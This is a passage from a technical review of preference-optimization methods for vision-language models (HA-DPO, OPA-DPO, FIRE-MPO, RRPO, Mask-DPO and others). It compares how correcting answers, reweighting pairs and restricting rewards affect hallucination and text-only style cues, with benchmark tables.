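Zhao and colleagues automated the correction for HA-DPO, using 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have labelled many regions of each image. GPT-4 used those labels to correct a model's descriptions, without seeing the images. It then wrote three new versions of each description, original and corrected, with instructions not to change any information.

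To test whether this last step matters, Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, with and without it. They then measured how repetitive the model's descriptions were. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were distinct at several values of $\beta$, which sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. Before this training, MiniGPT-4 scored 98.0%.

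| $\beta$ | Original and corrected answers in different styles | Both answers in GPT-4's style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

Without the shared style, the model eventually repeated the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions. A high $\beta$ mostly prevented this. The result suggests that a consistent difference in style can move a policy far from its starting point. But the repetition doesn't show whether the model learned style instead of visual accuracy. Rewriting also multiplied the number of examples, which may have helped stabilise training.

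Rewriting doesn't guarantee that the two answers match in length or style. In one published example about skiers, GPT-4's first rewrite of the uncorrected description has about 80 words and ends with a sentence on "thrilling exploration", while its first rewrite of the corrected description has about 40 words and no such sentence. Across the dataset, though, length is only a weak cue.

HA-DPO reduced hallucination only slightly. The share of hallucinated sentences in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell from 36.7% to 34.0%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's easiest set of questions rose from 51% to 86%, but it had answered "yes" 99% of the time before HA-DPO training, so much of the gain came from answering "yes" less often. When Yang and colleagues tested the released HA-DPO version of LLaVA on AMBER, its hallucination rate was 35.6%, compared with 34.7% for the model without HA-DPO training. One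 possible reason for the small effect is that GPT-4 reworded the rejected answers, so they contain the model's mistakes but not its own wording.

### OPA-DPO makes the corrections probable first

Yang and colleagues kept the model's original answer as the rejected one and changed the model before DPO. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 questions from RLAIF-V, with random sampling.
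2. GPT-4V receives the image, the question, the model's answer and RLAIF-V's chosen answer as a reference. It scores each sentence and rewrites faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised training on the corrected answers and the reference answers makes both more probable.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer each of these two answers to its original one, with the model from step 3 as the reference model.

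The third step follows from the argument that DPO can't teach answers the reference model would almost never write. The table shows AMBER results with and without each stage of training.

| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
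| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

If the supervised step lets DPO learn from corrections it couldn't use before, DPO should lower the rate more after that step. In percentage points, it didn't for the smaller model, where the rate fell by 12.1 points without the supervised step and 11.6 after it. For the larger model, the drop doubled from 4.3 to 8.6 points. On Object HalBench, DPO lowered the rate by more points without the supervised step at both model sizes.

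Proportional drops may be a fairer comparison, since a lower starting rate leaves less to remove. By that measure, DPO did better after the supervised step in three of the four comparisons. For example, it cut the smaller model's AMBER rate by 50% after that step, compared with 35% without it. This suggests that the supervised step helps DPO somewhat, in addition to having a large effect of its own.

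The supervised step also trains the model further on correct answers, which could help even if the probability of those answers before DPO made no difference. A useful control would give the model the same amount of supervised training on accurate answers to other questions, then run DPO on the original corrections.

Supervised training on good answers can also increase hallucination. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their RLHF-V model on 1,200 image descriptions that GPT-4V had written from scratch. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They concluded that it had learned to give more detail than it could recognize. A corrected answer stays closer to the model's usual level of detail, which may be why OPA-DPO's supervised step had the opposite effect.

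More data did little for the supervised step alone, but it lowered the full method's hallucination rate from 15.1% with 2,400 examples to 11.6% with 4,800. The DPO stage therefore seems to teach something that the supervised step doesn't. But this stage also includes two terms beyond the text pairs. An image term trains the model to assign a good answer a lower probability when the image is damaged, and an anchor term keeps good answers from losing probability. Without these terms, the smaller model's hallucination rate was 16.2%, so the text pairs and supervised step produced most of the improvement. However, removing the terms also left 15.1% of its descriptions stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

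### Fewer hallucinations and less detail

OPA-DPO reduced hallucinations much more than it reduced coverage. The smaller model's hallucination rate fell by two thirds, while it mentioned 7% fewer of the listed objects. Random omissions wouldn't explain this, but the model could have been leaving out objects it was unsure about. Its results on POPE's hardest questions look more like caution than better vision. The precision of its "yes" answers rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it said "yes" less often.

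*OPA-DPO*, Microsoft Research's blog post about the method, also describes the trained models as conservative. In its example, a photograph of three walkers, the trained model leaves out the trees and backpacks. Yang and colleagues say the omitted details are often not central. But in another of their examples, a young man sits on steps looking at his phone, and the trained model describes his sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti without mentioning the phone.

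The method has also worked on a more recent model. Microsoft Research reports that 2,400 examples lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-OneVision by 43.2%.

Whether correction works better than sampling both answers from the model depends on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter OPA-DPO model with the released RLAIF-V model. On AMBER, OPA-DPO had a lower hallucination rate (11.6% vs. 16.2%) but also lower coverage (47.9% vs. 50.4%). On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V had the lower hallucination rate (38% vs. 45%). OPA-DPO used less than a third as much data, though it relied on GPT-4V.

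### When the corrector's wording becomes a cue

In RLHF-V and OPA-DPO, the corrected answer is always the chosen one, so a model that can recognise the corrector's wording can identify the chosen answer without the image. OPA-DPO's instructions increase this risk because they let GPT-4V add a sentence when the answer lacks essential information, and only chosen answers receive these additions. In one example, the model describes a man playing a video game in a living room, and GPT-4V adds a sentence about the room's "festive atmosphere" and Christmas decorations. OPA-DPO also prefers reference answers to the model's own, which can likewise let a model tell the answers apart by who wrote them.

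The trained model may have learned some of this wording. Two of its published descriptions end with a sentence about the "overall atmosphere", while the untrained model's descriptions of the same photographs don't. AMBER counts mentions of objects that aren't in the image, so it can't penalise a sentence that mentions none. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but a developer could check by counting such sentences before and after training.

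A text-only experiment suggests that correction can help despite the authorship cue. For *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer and Llama-3-8B-Instruct every rejected one, so authorship perfectly predicted the label in both. GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answers in one dataset and wrote its own from scratch in the other. Training on the revised pairs produced better results than training on the pairs written from scratch or on either of two datasets in which a judge chose between sampled answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit the smaller differences within each revised pair. The revised answers were probably also more likely under Llama, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

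An original answer and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39% shared by two answers that Llama wrote itself. The revision instructions asked for clarity and engagement as well as correctness. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Parisian restaurants and added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

### Letting the model correct itself

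Another way to avoid the corrector's wording is to tell the model what is wrong and let it rewrite its own answer. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) first measured how much each kind of correction changed an answer's probability, using 200 LLaVA-1.5-7B descriptions that contained hallucinations. GPT-4V's corrections were usually much less probable per token than the originals, while LLaVA's own were about as probable. GPT-4V also had instructions to add detail, so strictly minimal corrections might show a smaller gap.

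Their method, AVES-DPO, uses two object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models to check the objects, attributes and relationships in each description. LLaVA then removes or replaces the errors and adds missing details. The same models check the new version, and Lim and colleagues discard any description that still contains errors after three attempts.

Training on 5,200 of these pairs lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 32.5% to 12.6%, but it also lowered coverage from 50.5% to 40.8%, a much larger loss than OPA-DPO's. The repeated checks may contribute to this loss, because a description with fewer claims is more likely to pass. The results were weaker for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose hallucination rate fell from 31.0% to 17.6% on AMBER but rose from 54% to 58% on MMHal-Bench.

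Using the model's own words for both answers removes the authorship cue, but the rejected answer is still a first draft and the chosen one is a checked rewrite. The rewrite may have its own recognisable form, even if the two answers have similar average probabilities.

### Correcting wrong answers and corrupting right ones

The medical study by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues offers a neater solution, called FIRE-MPO. The model first answers a question about a medical image. If the answer is wrong, an editor corrects the error, and the original becomes the rejected answer. If the answer is right, the original becomes the chosen answer, and the editor inserts a plausible medical error to make the rejected one. For written reports, the editor may change only two or three words per sentence, and swapping in a synonym doesn't count.

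This makes signs of editing much less useful as a cue, because the edited answer is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The base model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answers 55% of SLAKE's test questions correctly. If it does equally well on the training questions, always picking the unedited answer would be right in 55% of pairs. Also taking into account whether each question is closed or open could raise this to about 59%, because the base model answers closed questions more accurately. If the corrected answer were always chosen, detecting edits perfectly would identify the chosen answer in every pair.

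The balance between corrected and corrupted answers depends on the model's accuracy. If the model answers 95% of questions correctly, most pairs would contain a corrupted answer, and the unedited answer would almost always be the chosen one. A developer could fix this by keeping equal numbers of corrected and corrupted answers for each type of question. The inserted errors could still differ from the model's natural ones, so a text-only classifier would remain a useful check.

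### Three kinds of pairs and three losses

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT on every combination of three kinds of pairs and three losses to separate the effect of the pairs from that of the loss. In the "reference style" pairs, both answers use the short format of the dataset's reference answers. The table shows accuracy on SLAKE.

| Pairs | DPO loss | MMedPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
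|---|---|---|---|
| Reference style | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| MMedPO's pairs | 63.4% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| FIRE-MPO's pairs | 64.3% | 66.3% | 68.1% |

FIRE-MPO's pairs did best with every loss. They beat the reference-style pairs by 2.3 points with DPO and by 4.3 points with FIRE-MPO's own loss, which rewards only the phrases that differ. But even the weakest combination of pairs and loss scored almost 7 points above the untrained model's 55%, so most of the gain didn't require the model's own phrasing.

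SLAKE has 1,061 test questions, so 2.3 points amount to about 24 questions, and chance could explain much of that difference. A separate style ablation gives 63.6% for what appears to be the same combination of FIRE-MPO's pairs and DPO, instead of 64.3%. The ablation also includes VQA-RAD, where the result reversed:

| Style of both answers | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, overall | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, overall |
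|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's | 80.8% | 52.4% | 62.1% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 61.2% |
| The model's own | 79.4% | 55.4% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 39.5% | 58.1% |

In both rows, the two answers in each pair match in style. The rows differ mainly in whether that style is the model's own, and using the model's own style gives no consistent advantage. On VQA-RAD's open questions, training the model on pairs in its own style left it slightly below its untrained score of 40.5%.

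Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues attribute the reversal to VQA-RAD's short answers, which make the two styles differ less. That would explain a tie better than a 3-point loss. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against the references, and it may have been more likely to mark short answers in the reference format as correct. The gap is only 14 answers out of 451 test questions, so chance may also play a part.

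Matching the style within each pair had a clearer effect than using the model's own style, since pairs with mismatched styles did worse than both kinds of matched pairs on every dataset. Nam and Jeong found a much larger advantage for answers the model wrote itself, but their pairs were long image descriptions. A short medical answer may be fairly probable for the model in either style, which would make this experiment a mild test of the off-policy problem.

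Ordinary DPO on pairs in the model's own style doesn't always help. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, fell from about 63% to 62% on SLAKE after DPO on what appear to be the same kind of pairs, but it improved with FIRE-MPO's loss. Even with the full method, HuatuoGPT scored below Lingshu, another medical model of the same size, on both closed and open questions in the two datasets. All of these tests use radiology images, so they are weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

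### What happens when the corrector is wrong

Correctors miss some errors and flag some true statements. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments on about 250 sentences from 20 images. GPT-4, given only Visual Genome's labels, caught 89% of the hallucinated sentences, but 11% of the sentences it flagged were true. If a description has three false sentences and GPT-4 has an independent 89% chance of catching each one, about 30% of such descriptions will still contain an error after correction.

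False alarms can teach a model to leave out true details. In the skiing example, GPT-4 flagged a sentence about snow on the slope and trees behind it because they weren't in the labels, even though its own correction describes a snowy hill. Adding human-written facts about each image raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 88% to 96%, but this extra work would make a large training set expensive.

Errors that the corrector misses do less harm than errors missed by a judge ranking two separate answers. They normally appear in both the original and the corrected answer, so DPO doesn't directly favour them. DPO does make an error more likely if it appears only in the chosen answer, and the corrector can introduce such errors. Yang and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations. OPA-DPO's supervised step also trains the model on any errors GPT-4V missed, because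 it uses the whole corrected answer.

A second check can catch some of these problems. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini review existing preference pairs against their images, then has GPT-4.1-mini check the repaired pairs before they enter the training set. A pair passes the first review if either model approves it. If each model independently approved 20% of bad pairs, 36% of bad pairs would pass. Requiring both models to approve would reduce that to 4%, but would also reject more good pairs.

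All of these methods need a source of visual information that is more reliable than the model in training. OPA-DPO uses GPT-4V, which hallucinated in 45.9% of its own answers on the human-labelled test by Yu and colleagues. Correcting an answer against a reference is probably easier than writing one, and current models are better at correcting than GPT-4V. But a developer training the strongest available model would have to rely on people, specialised detectors or existing labels instead.

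## Can the training objective make up for biased pairs?

A different training objective can partly make up for biased pairs, but the methods that do this best have only been tested on reward models. Li and colleagues argue that developers can't realistically remove every text-only cue from a dataset, because even large and varied datasets contain cues that people don't notice. They leave the pairs unchanged and adjust how much each one counts. Wadhawan and colleagues, who built VaPR, instead control the wording of the answers before training. A third group of methods rewards only the words that differ between the two answers, which requires both a new objective and carefully built pairs.

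### Weighting pairs with a text-only twin

Li and colleagues train two copies of the same reward model side by side. The main model gets the image, and its twin gets only the text. Each pair's weight is the twin's share of the combined loss:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sa}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\,w\,\mathcal{L}\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's loss on the pair, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the twin's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the loss that trains the main model. Training treats $w$ as a fixed number, so it can't lower the main model's loss by changing $w$. Developers discard the twin after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

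| Hypothetical pair | Twin's loss | Main model's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording gives the answer away | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| The wording points to the wrong answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both models find the pair easy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Both models get the pair wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

A loss of 0.05 means that the twin gives the chosen answer a 95% probability of winning, and a loss of 1.5 means a 22% probability. The pair with the higher loss therefore counts about eight times as much as the other.

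The last two rows show a weakness. If the main model learns exactly the same cue as its twin, every weight is 0.5 and the method does nothing. It works only if the twin relies on the cue more than the main model does. A small initial difference may be enough, since a pair that is slightly easier for the twin gets less weight, which slows the main model's learning of that cue and lowers the weight further.

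Li and colleagues also derive the weight for the case where both models fit the data as well as possible. It is about $1/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the twin's remaining uncertainty that the image removes. The weight would therefore range from 0.5, when the image removes none of that uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. A weight as low as 0.09 can only occur while the main model is still behind its twin, so much of the method's effect probably arises during training, before the models reach this best fit.

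### What the reweighting achieves

Reweighting raised average accuracy on datasets built differently from the training dataset from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, which is expected because the cue helps on those pairs. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, the gap in accuracy between pairs the text-only model gets right and pairs it gets wrong, shrank in all six combinations of training and test data. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on the other datasets, while the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions gained 6.4 and 6.8.

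The better reward models also picked better answers. The table shows GPT-4o's grades for the answers each reward model chose as the best of 64 from InternVL2-8B. It lists results for ordinary training first and reweighting second. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills.

| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
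| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine grades. With ordinary training, three of the nine were worse than no selection, and reweighting raised all three above that baseline.

The choice of data still mattered more than the objective. An ordinary reward model trained on VLFeedback beat the reweighted POVID and RLHF-V models on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, and was within 0.01 of the better of the two on MMHal-V. VLFeedback is much larger, but Li and colleagues' scaling test suggests that its size explains little of its accuracy advantage.

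Reweighting also can't add visual examples that a dataset lacks. If the wording alone identifies the preferred answer in 99.5% of POVID's 16,336 training pairs, as it does in the test pairs, the text-only twin fails on only about 80 training pairs.

### Is there a version for DPO?

Li and colleagues tested their method only on reward models. The twin could in principle be a second DPO policy that never receives the image, but it is an open question whether this would work, because changing a policy's implicit rewards also changes the text it generates.

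The closest DPO method is *DA-DPO*, which estimates how easy each pair is before training. It combines the gap in CLIP scores and the reference gap into a multiplier $\hat\beta$ between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, which enters the loss as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big)$$

An easy pair then needs only half as much change in the policy to reach the same loss. A pair's weight in the gradient is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the ordinary margin, so at the start of training the easiest pair has twice the weight of the hardest. Its weight drops below the hardest pair's once both margins pass about 0.88, and at a margin of 2 it is less than a third as large. The method therefore does more to limit how far the policy goes on easy pairs than to stop the policy from learning them first.

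In the experiments, the cumulative reward gap between the easiest and hardest pairs was smaller than with ordinary DPO, which follows fairly directly from the design. Neither measure of difficulty isolates differences in wording, so replacing both with the loss of a text-only twin would bring the method closer to Li and colleagues' idea.

### The risk of favouring mislabelled pairs

A text-only twin can also fail on a pair because the label is wrong. If a cue agrees with the truly better answer in 95% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 2% of pairs at random, the cue disagrees with the recorded label in 6.8% of pairs, and 28% of those are mislabelled. Giving these pairs more weight would also give wrong labels more weight. A mislabelled pair that both models get wrong has a weight of 0.5, which is moderate but over five times the weight of the first pair in the table above.

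This risk depends on where the labels come from. The calculation suits datasets in which a person or a model ranks answers. The risk is smaller when the label comes from the way someone built the pair. If GPT-4V introduces an error while correcting an answer, the corrected answer still has GPT-4V's style, so the twin still agrees with the label and the pair loses weight. Li and colleagues did not test their method with deliberately wrong labels.

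Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, worry about the same problem in ordinary DPO, which already gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. Some of their rejected answers come from a model whose image they had masked. Such an answer can be right by luck, for example when the question is about the colour of a brown bear. Their loss is

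$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{q}\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)^q\big), \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the DPO loss. At $q=1$, a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label by a margin of 3 has a gradient weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.95 under DPO, so a wrong label does little damage. However, the model also learns more slowly from hard pairs with correct labels.

In 100 pairs that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand, the mislabelled ones generally had smaller margins, so their method raises $q$ when margins are small. DA-DPO does nearly the reverse, protecting pairs with small gaps because it treats them as the most instructive. Both approaches can be right for their own data, because a small gap may mean a subtle visual error or no error at all, and the gap alone doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues also set $q$ from the average margin of a batch for stability,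 so their method is poorly suited to isolating single bad pairs.

### Rewarding only the words that differ

Instead of changing how much a pair counts, a developer can change which words in it count. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, do this for models that answer questions about videos. Their method, RRPO, adds up implicit rewards only over the $N$ phrases that differ:

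$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\hat r_{w,i} - \hat r_{l,i}\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}} = -\log\sigma(u) + \alpha\, D$$

The terms $\hat r_{w,i}$ and $\hat r_{l,i}$ are the rewards of the $i$-th differing phrase in the chosen and rejected answers. Shared words add no reward, even if they come after the first difference. The penalty $D$ is the KL divergence between the reference model's and the policy's next-token probabilities, summed over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

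The penalty guards against a new shortcut. A model rewarded only for key phrases could learn to produce those phrases without a complete or coherent answer around them. Sarkar and Etemad trained LongVU-7B, an open video model, with and without each part, and averaged the change in accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Training | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.7 |
| Phrase rewards without the penalty | 0.6 |
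| Whole-answer rewards with the penalty | 1.7 |
| Phrase rewards with the penalty (RRPO) | 2.5 |

Phrase rewards alone did no better than DPO. Most of the gain came from the penalty, and the phrase rewards added 0.8 points. Sarkar and Etemad also argue that RRPO has smaller gradients, but they show only that the upper limit on the gradient is lower, so the actual gradients may not be smaller. Their drift measurement is more convincing. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 1 after RRPO and 20 after DPO.

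### Why phrase rewards need matched answers

This approach requires two answers that are nearly the same. If they differ only in "four" and "six", the reward applies to the count. But if two models write their answers freely, the "differing phrases" cover nearly all of both answers, so the loss is close to ordinary DPO and rewards style as well.

Sarkar and Etemad avoid this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite long correct answers to include the model's wrong claims, so that both versions share a structure. FIRE-MPO's edits are small for the same reason. Developers who use restricted rewards therefore still have to clean the data. Restricting the reward also doesn't remove cues in the replaced words themselves, such as an editor's habit of turning black couches orange.

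*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser restriction that doesn't require matched answers. It works with text-only models and uses a separate model to check each sentence for factual errors. The loss includes only the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. Because it includes those sentences whole, their style still affects the loss.

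Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from different sources and measured the share of correct sentences in its answers to 177 questions. The last column is the average number of sentences per question.

| Training pairs | Mask used? | Correct sentences | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.2% | 5.3 |
| The model's own answers | No | 68.4% | 3.7 |
| The model's own answers | Yes | 77.5% | 4.0 |
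| Answers from another model, InternLM2-7B | Yes | 59.4% | 4.0 |
| The model's own answers, with a reference document shown only for the chosen ones | Yes | 39.4% | 12.6 |

The mask helped by 9 points when the model had written both answers under the same conditions. It didn't prevent the loss in the last row, where training made the model less accurate. Gu and colleagues attribute this loss to the different prompts. The length of the answers suggests, more specifically, that the model learned to write in the detail that the document had made possible, and then had to invent that detail when it had no document. This version also scored below the untrained model under a second evaluation method.

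This is the closest to a direct test of whether a restricted reward can make up for mismatched pairs, and the result is discouraging. However, the test used factual questions without images, and its sentence-level mask is much coarser than a phrase-level one.

### Where the reward goes in medical reports

FIRE-MPO combines phrase rewards with closely matched pairs. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared it with MMedPO and DPO on correct X-ray reports. FIRE-MPO gave medical words the highest reward of the three methods in 59% of reports, compared with 27% for MMedPO and 14% for DPO. It gave the other words the highest reward in only 30% of reports, so it wasn't simply raising the probability of everything in the report. This confirms that the loss puts reward where its designers intended, but doesn't show that the model learned to read the medical findings from the image.

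FIRE-MPO adds a second comparison, which pairs the same two answers with a copy of the image in which noise hides the relevant lesion, and reverses the preference. A text-only cue can't satisfy both comparisons, because it favours the same answer each time. But the reversed comparison has only a tenth of the weight of the first. A policy that relied entirely on the wording would still lower its loss by widening the margin between the answers until it reached $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Ordinary training would produce the same margin from a cue that favoured the preferred answer 91% of the time. In an ablation, adding the reversed comparison raised accuracy from 67.5% to 68.1% on SLAKE and from 58.8% to 60.3% on VQA-RAD, but lowered the score for X-ray reports from 81.8 to 80.7.

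The KL penalty made a far larger difference to the reports. FIRE-MPO penalises divergence between the reference model and the policy in both directions. Without either penalty, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's report score fell from 80.7 to 58.4, below the 71.6 it had before any preference training. Either penalty alone prevented this drop, with scores of 81.0 and 78.8. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy on SLAKE by less than 3 points and hardly changed it on VQA-RAD, so the collapse seems specific to long answers.

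It may also be specific to that model. The scores without the penalties are identical to Mask-DPO's in the paper's main comparison. Mask-DPO does not use the reversed image comparison, so the ablation probably removed that as well. On Qwen3-VL-4B, Mask-DPO raised the report score from 72.2 to 75.1.

On SLAKE, FIRE-MPO's loss beat DPO by 1.8 points when both used the reference-style pairs. But the two answers in those pairs already matched in style, so this result doesn't show how well the loss handles pairs with an obvious style cue.

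### Length correction and added context

Correcting the objective for length doesn't by itself make a vision-language model pay more attention to its input. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tested DPO and two variants, SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, and RDPO, which adds a correction for length. Each training example had an image, a question and a helpful caption. They measured how much the margin shrank when they removed the caption:

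$$\mathrm{CPG} = \Delta(\text{with caption}) - \Delta(\text{without caption})$$

The values clustered near zero for all three objectives. The models still had the image, and a model that read it well might not need the caption, so a value near zero doesn't prove a text-only shortcut. Across several models, though, higher values went with fewer hallucinations.

Ko and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards a larger difference. Training Qwen2-VL-2B with it lowered the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench by a relative 36%. The same formula could target text-only cues if developers removed the image instead of the caption. A reward that depends only on the answers' wording would then be the same in both margins and cancel out. But the full loss also contains ordinary DPO terms computed with and without the caption, which would still reward the cue.
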